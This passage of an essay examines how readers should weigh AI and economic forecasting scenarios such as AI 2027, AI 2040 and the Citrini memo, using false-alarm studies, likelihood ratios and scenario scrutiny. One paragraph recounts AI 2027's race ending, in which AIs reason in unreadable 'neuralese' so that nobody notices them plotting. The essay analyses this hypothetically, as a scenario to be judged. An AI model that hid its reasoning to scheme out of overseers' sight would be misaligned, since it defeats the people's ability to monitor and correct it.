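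Aschenbrenner has published no running list of revised dates like the AI Futures Project's, so newspapers had no postponement to report. Authors who revise their dates in public give critics a headline each time, which they could avoid until the deadline by staying silent. This discourages public revision, and readers who want honest revisions make the problem worse when they treat each one as an admission of error.

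### What false alarms do to trust

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 predictions did not mention uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of such failures makes the public less willing to believe the underlying science, though they did not measure trust. They also point out that people can only see apocalyptic forecasts fail, since nobody would be left to record a success. The same is true of the race ending of *AI 2027*.

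Studies of weather warnings come closer to measuring the harm from false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. It estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas. Presumably some residents had stopped taking shelter. False alarms seem to matter less for hurricanes. *Crying Wolf* (Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, 1998) surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in one summer had prompted evacuation orders and then struck elsewhere, and found that the false alarms had little effect on whether people would leave next time. One reason may be that people have days to weigh a hurricane forecast for themselves,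 whereas tornado warnings come often and at short notice.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people in a laboratory use forecasts to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. They varied how often the advice to treat them proved unnecessary. Small differences in the false alarm rate hardly mattered. Adding the probability of freezing led to better decisions and made people more likely to follow the advice.

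It would be a stretch to derive a percentage for AI scenarios from these studies. *AI 2027* was a single warning rather than a series, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved the date before it arrived, which is more like forecasting that a storm will come later than forecasting one that never comes. The road experiment is the most useful of these studies because it suggests that stating a probability protects trust. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had stated probabilities, but most of the audience saw only a title with a year in it. When Kokotajlo testified to the Senate in September 2026, he gave odds instead.

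The invitation shows that Congress was still willing to hear him after the postponement. It is harder to tell whether the White House was, since Krishnan's irritation is the only evidence and nobody has polled officials before and after the revision. The postponement may also reduce his influence later. The November 2026 update calls for an industry-wide pause, and an official who remembers the word "postponed" could easily justify waiting for the next revision.

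### Did anyone reverse a decision?

Marcus wrote that later dates meant "a lot of things need to be reconsidered", including national policy and an economy that companies were rebuilding "around a myth". No government or large investor appears to have said that it reversed a decision because the *AI 2027* team moved its dates. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in early 2026, but that followed a dispute over terms of use.

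The reported holdings of Aschenbrenner's fund, by contrast, more than tripled between September 2025 and March 2026, when the *AI 2027* dates were at their latest. Its later sale was unrelated to those dates. 80,000 Hours had focused on AGI because of the chance that it would arrive by 2030, and that reasoning still held with a median forecast of 2030.

Few of these choices depended on whether the date was 2027 or 2030. A data centre that takes two years to build is worth starting in either case, and so is a law that takes two years to pass. The people most exposed to a revision are those who did something that made sense only if the early date was right, such as a student who dropped out of a degree or a donor who spent everything at once. In November 2025, when the date moved later, they could not have undone those choices, though perhaps they no longer needed to once it moved earlier again.

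## How much should a scenario change a reader's mind?

Anyone who changes their plans after reading a scenario is treating it as evidence, which can be strong or weak. Many critics start with what the author stands to gain, but that doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. Aschenbrenner's essays advertised him to investors, Van Geelen sells research, and the AI Futures Project wants governments to slow AI down. Rejecting their forecasts for these reasons alone would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

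An author's interests should count much more against the claims in a scenario that readers have to take on trust than against those they can check. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is rotten may be right, even though he will earn money if she believes him. His interest matters only if she can't go up to the attic and look.

### What publication alone proves

A scenario's publication is itself evidence, though usually weak. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable publication is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless.

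Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25 (1 to 4), to the claim that AI companies will automate their own research by 2029. A well-known advocate then publishes a scenario in which they do. If the advocate had a 0.9 probability of publishing when the claim is true and 0.8 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.28, a probability of about 22%. A test that comes out positive with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false has a ratio of 3, so a positive result raises the odds to 0.75 and the probability to about 43%. The table also shows the results if the advocate stays silent or the test comes out negative. All the figures are invented.

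| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate publishes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% |
| Advocate stays silent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Test is positive | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 43% |
| Test is negative | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 11% |

Using 0.8 doesn't imply that the advocate is lying. People who have expected rapid AI progress for years will sincerely write about it whether or not they are right, just as lifelong sceptics will write rebuttals. The advocate's silence would have been more informative, because someone who nearly always publishes may have held back after seeing discouraging evidence, but readers rarely notice such silence.

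Ten advocates who each decided independently to publish would have a combined ratio of 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2, slightly more than the test's. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because people who write about AI read one another's work, share drafts and sometimes share staff. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* come from largely the same team, so a reader who has already taken one into account should change their mind very little on learning that the other exists.

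A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against its author's interest. A team that hopes governments will slow AI down has little reason to announce that AI is progressing more slowly than it thought. So when the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast dates in 2025, that was better evidence of slow progress than another sceptic's essay would have been.

### When the author chooses the evidence

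The evidence in a scenario can give readers much more reason to change their minds than the scenario's publication does. But the author chose which evidence to include, and that affects what readers can conclude from it.

If the advocate ran the same test once and reported a positive result, the reader should move from 20% to 43%. Now suppose the advocate ran five independent tests and would report a positive result if at least one was positive. That would happen 99% of the time if the claim is true and 67% of the time if it is false, a ratio of only about 1.5, so the reader should move to about 27%. If the reader learned that exactly one of the five was positive, the ratio would be 0.19 and the probability would fall to about 4%. The advocate's report is accurate in all three cases and may use the same words.

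AI has dozens of benchmarks, and scores on some rise much faster than on others. An author can make progress look fast without falsifying anything by plotting the benchmark with the fastest gains.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this problem in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, the interested party can hide facts but can't invent them. A reader who knows what kind of facts the party must have can assume the worst about anything missing. The party then does better to disclose everything, since the reader would otherwise assume something worse than the truth. Readers who don't know what to ask for can't do this, but they may still learn the truth if there are several parties with sufficiently opposed interests, because each side will disclose what the other left out. Competition between parties who want the same thing generally isn't enough.

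The model helps with only part of a scenario. If an author leaves out facts about past computing power, a rival can supply them, but nobody can yet supply facts about 2028.

### Taking a scenario apart

Most scenarios contain five kinds of material, and each needs a different check, much as Hodges gave each use of a bad model its own test.

| Part | What it contains | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
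| Measured trend | Figures for things that have already happened | Look them up, and look for trends the author left out |
| Model | The rule that turns those figures into later ones | Change an assumption and see how far the result moves |
| Conditional steps | Claims that one event would lead to another | Ask who could prevent it, and whether they would want to |
| Narrative detail | Names, scenes and headlines | Remove it and see whether the ending changes |
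| Recommendation | What somebody should do | Ask whether it would still be worth doing if the story is wrong |

The author's motives matter most for the conditional steps, which often rest on the author's judgement alone, and least for the measured trends, which anyone can look up. Narrative detail deserves almost no weight as evidence, though the experiments on the conjunction effect suggest that it is often the most persuasive part.

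### *AI 2027* on early 2026

In the early 2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain uses its newest model, Agent-1, in its own research and makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. If China stole the model, Chinese research could speed up by nearly as much.

The scenario extends measured trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores in roughly straight lines through 2026. These projections are its easiest parts to check, and events have so far moved somewhat more slowly than it described.

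The model is what the authors call the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest. If the multiplier doesn't affect the growth of computing power, then:

overall speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × multiplier

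Algorithms account for half of overall AI progress, so a 1.5 multiplier on algorithmic progress makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast. By January 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's next model can triple the pace of algorithmic progress, which doubles the pace of overall progress. A reader who thinks AI is improving three times as fast has overestimated the speed by 50%.

Some sceptics object that researchers need computing power for their experiments, so adding thousands of AI researchers would only lengthen the queue for the same chips. Scott Alexander gives the team's reply in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The team listed ways faster or cleverer researchers could get more from the same chips. It also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most expected to be somewhat faster. Their answers were informed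 guesses about a situation nobody had experienced. Measuring how much AI actually speeds up a company's research would be a better test, and METR has begun to estimate this.

The theft step is a conditional claim about what China would gain from stealing Agent-1. OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by running Agent-1 on an enormous stock of chips. In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and running copies of a stolen model would leave less of it for experiments. China could well gain less than OpenBrain even if the theft went perfectly.

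Alexander also doubts a later step in the scenario, in which superintelligent AI transforms industry in about a year. During the Second World War, it took Ford three years after the American government asked for a bomber factory at Willow Run to turn out a bomber an hour there. Alexander writes "I have to admit I'm skeptical", though he adds that his co-authors have done their research and his own reasons are vague. A co-author's doubts are a good guide to where a story is weakest, because co-authors know the story well and don't want to discredit it.

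A reader can test how much a detail matters by removing it from the story. The team argued about whether to give its AI superhuman powers of persuasion, which make many readers stop believing the scenario. Alexander says the story changes little if they assume this is impossible, so it is a poor reason to reject the rest. "Neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read, matters much more. In the race ending, the AIs reason in it instead of English, so nobody notices them plotting. In the other ending, the company keeps them reasoning in English and accepts somewhat weaker models.

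Alexander, speaking only for himself, hopes that researchers deciding whether to adopt neuralese will remember it as "the decision that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing". His implied advice against neuralese doesn't depend on the scenario coming true. An AI company has good reasons to want reasoning its staff can read, even if China never steals anything and superintelligence is decades away.

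### The Citrini memo on workers' share of income

Citrini (2026) describes an imagined June 2028 in which workers' share of American GDP is 46%, down from 56% in 2024 and 64% in 1974. The government mostly taxes income from work, so its receipts are 12% below the official projections just as more households need help.

The labor share is falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in records going back to 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, and reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since 1929. The 49.6% can't be compared with the memo's 56% for 2024 because the two figures measure different things. Comparing them would wrongly suggest a fall of more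 than six points in two years, faster than in the memo's scenario.

The memo's model attributes the fall since 2024 to AI, but the official share has been falling for decades. It was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), so it fell by about 11 points in 26 years, mostly before AI could do much office work. GDN Online mentions weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Given that trend, a new low is likely whether or not AI is speeding up the fall, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a record low is little evidence for the model's attribution.

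The speed of the fall is a better test. The memo has the share falling 10 points in four years, or 2.5 a year, compared with an average fall of about 0.4 a year since 2000. In the second quarter of 2026 it fell by 0.9 points, from 53.7%, faster than the memo's pace. One quarter is too short to show a trend, because the share rises and falls with profits. If it kept falling that fast for another year or two, readers would have good reason to take the memo's model more seriously.

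The memo's disaster also depends on conditional steps, above all the government failing to replace the lost income in time. Van Geelen and Shah concede that the government readily ran deficits of 15% during the Covid pandemic, but they answer that people expected that crisis to pass. In the story, Congress argues over payments to displaced workers and a public claim on AI profits but agrees on neither. In a LessWrong discussion of the Citrini Research memo, one reader wondered why the central bank couldn't create money and hand it out. Another replied that there is a big difference between "The Fed Can" and "The Fed Will". The reply is right, but it moves the argument from economics to politics. A reader who thinks Congress would act under pressure can accept everything the memo predicts about AI and still expect a much milder outcome.

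Another step is that displaced workers find no comparable work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, gives the standard reply, using an example from the strategist Tom Lee. Farming once employed 30% to 40% of workers and now employs 2% to 5%, but people moved into other work. Van Geelen and Shah anticipated this reply, arguing that AI, unlike a freezer or a tractor, keeps getting better at the jobs people would move to. So the farming example answers them only if AI stays bad at many jobs, which depends on the technology.

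The former product manager who earned $180,000 and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber is narrative detail, and so are the protesters who blockade Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks. Neither adds evidence, and the story would end the same way without them.

Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, turned the memo into something that can be scored. Its contract pays out if three of these five things happen before July 2028:

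- unemployment goes above 10%
- the S&P 500 falls more than 30% from its level when the contract began
- house prices fall more than 10% in a year in any of six big cities
- workers' share of gross domestic income falls below 50%
- consumer prices fall over a year

Kalshi traders first put the chance of a payout at about 10%, and by March 2026 at just over 30%. But a payout requires less than the memo describes. A stock market crash and a slump in Phoenix house prices would meet two of the conditions even if AI caused neither. The third-quarter figure of 49.6% may already have met another, if Kalshi counts it, although Crosby still described unemployment as relatively low in September. A payout would therefore only weakly support the memo's model. High unemployment among office workers while company profits and AI spending kept rising would support it much more strongly, because few other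 causes would produce that combination.

The memo recommends that investors check which of their holdings depend on office workers keeping their incomes, and that society prepare. Checking holdings takes an afternoon, and an investor can think it worthwhile without believing that unemployment will reach 10.2%.

### *AI 2040* on the agreement

*AI 2040* separates its recommendation, a deal between the United States and China, from its predictions about what would follow. At the start, the AI Futures Project predicts that many companies in several countries would be "scaling slowly and safely together" once all AI research is public.

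This passage relies little on measured trends. The team starts from a forecast that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and needs that forecast to explain why a deal is urgent. Readers who reject the forecast can still ask whether they would want the deal if it were true. The dates 2029 and 2040 are closer to narrative detail, because the team says it needed a concrete timeline to write a concrete story.

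Most of the argument is a series of conditional steps. If both countries publish their research, each can see what the other is doing. If they can see this, they can enforce limits, and if they enforce limits, companies will advance slowly enough to make AI safe. A sceptic should look for people who would gain from making one of these steps fail, such as a general who wants a secret laboratory or a company with a better method than it has published. The team has written supplements on secret projects and on verification, so a sceptic can argue with its specific answers.

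The team asks critics to compare the plan with other real plans rather than with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy". That is fair, but the plan also has to do better than doing nothing if governments adopt only part of it. Suppose, with invented values, that a deal that holds is worth 10, no deal is worth 0, and a deal that collapses is worth −5, because American companies would have published their methods and received nothing in return. If p is the chance that a signed deal holds, signing is worthwhile when 10p − 5(1 − p) > 0, or when p is above one in three. Someone who thinks the chance is lower can agree that a deal that holds would be the best outcome and still oppose signing. A story in which the deal holds can't settle this disagreement, which is about how likely that outcome is.

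### What scenario scrutiny can test

The team tested its own plan with scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a plausible story in which the plan succeeds. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the kinds of weakness this exposes.

Some proposals have no content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may find, when they try to write the story, that they don't know who would do what. Others rest on a bad analogy. One is to retrain workers, as governments did after earlier technologies, but AGI could also do the jobs the workers retrain for. Some proposals stop too early. The writer Gwern asks people who want to beat China to AGI what they would do in the year before China caught up, and many have no answer. Others don't address the immediate problem. Legal liability for AI companies may be useful, but it would not help OpenBrain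 decide what to do when its newest model may be disloyal and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

The best example comes from the team's own draft, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing, the team realised that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the technology needed didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and also changed its real-world priorities.

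Failing the test should change a reader's mind about a policy much more than passing it. Suppose a policy has an even chance of being good, and its supporter tries to write the story. Say the supporter manages a plausible one 95% of the time if the policy is good and 70% of the time if it is bad, because a determined writer can get around most problems (these figures are invented). Success then raises the chance that the policy is good only from 50% to 58%, while failure cuts it to about 14%. The AI Futures Project makes much the same point without numbers. It calls failure "a big red flag" and compares success to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to win the contract.

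The weakness is the 70%, because a supporter decides how the other characters behave and can make them cooperative without noticing. The team's remedy is to keep asking whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that everyone in the story is already doing what best serves their interests. One reader commented that this fails for governments whose leaders act on ego or whim, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The team also recommends outside reviewers, but the supporter usually chooses them too.

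It would be better to let people who want the policy to fail make the awkward decisions. If an opponent plays China, or picks the month in which the first violation comes to light, a bad policy will pass much less often. If good policies passed 70% of the time and bad ones 20%, a pass would raise the chance that the policy is good from 50% to 78%. Players in the team's tabletop exercises already follow the incentives of their roles, so the team would only have to invite more people who dislike the plan.

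Even a story that passes a hostile test covers only one future. The team admits that writing one can make its author overconfident, and that it is awkward to write "with 38% probability" in the middle of a story. It therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other futures. For a measure that isn't meant to solve everything, it suggests that the author find a scenario in which the measure matters, then ask how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to reach it.

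### Are there enough disinterested experts?

Readers who discount authors with a stake in AI may seem to have nobody left to read. The people who know most about advanced AI mostly work or used to work for AI companies, invest in them, or have jobs at organisations that warn about them. An academic with no stake may not have had access to the newest models.

But the discount applies only to what readers take on trust. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI gives him a better idea of which trends to look at, and readers can check those trends whatever he wants governments to do. A source's interest in a conclusion makes its word weaker evidence for that conclusion, but not evidence against it, so publication still raised the probability slightly in the example of the advocate.

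Two opposed authors are also more useful to a reader than one neutral author, who may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", have strong reason to find the flaws in *AI 2027*, and the *AI 2027* team has strong reason to find the flaws in their paper. This is the kind of opposition that Milgrom and Roberts had in mind, and readers can benefit from it by reading one more document.

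### The same discount for good news

Readers who apply this reasoning to warnings often forget to apply it to reassurances. Citadel Securities, whose rebuttal of the Citrini memo Lichtenberg summarised, makes money when people trade shares. Its figures on job advertisements may still be right, and a reader can check them. But the firm would probably have published something reassuring in most circumstances, so the fact that it did should change a reader's mind only about as much as an advocate's scenario would.

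Lichtenberg's article on the memo gives reasons for calm, including several chief executives' view that fears for jobs are overblown. One of them estimates that AI can't automate 70% of tasks because it can't keep up with constantly changing human context. Executives have little to gain from telling their staff and customers that the fears are justified, so they might well say this whether or not it was true.

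Deutsche Bank's research institute asked an AI tool how AI would affect jobs. The tool's forecast was that 92 million jobs would disappear by 2030 and 170 million would be created. The World Economic Forum had published the same two figures in January 2025, so the tool was very probably repeating them. Anyone who had already read the Forum's report should not have changed their mind because of the tool's forecast.

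### Acting on a low probability

A person can think a scenario is unlikely and still be right to act on it. If preparing costs C and would save L if the scenario came true, preparing is worthwhile when the probability is greater than C/L. A government that can spend $1 billion to avoid losses of $20 billion should do so at any probability above 5%. One LessWrong reader made this point about the Citrini Research memo, saying that even if the central bank has a 95% chance of getting its response right, an investor has to think about the other 5%.

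This often makes it unnecessary to argue about an author's motives. The final probabilities in the table above range from 11% to 43%, all above the 5% threshold, so the government should spend its $1 billion whether or not it trusts the advocate. If the preparations cost $7 billion, the threshold would be 35%. A positive test would then justify them but the advocate's scenario would not, so the government should pay for a test first.

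The same reasoning can justify far too many precautions. A government could list a hundred disasters that each have a small chance of happening, and it can't insure against all of them. A danger with a gripping scenario will tend to go to the top of the list, ahead of equally likely dangers that nobody has written about. The government also has to count any harm that a precaution does if the scenario is false. For example, a rule that slows down AI in medicine would lead to deaths even if AI was never going to be dangerous.

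Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. The $1 billion programme is worth its cost if the probability is 10% but not if it is 1%, and few people can tell those apart by how a story makes them feel. An official who wants to act on a low probability should be able to justify the figure without relying on the scenario.
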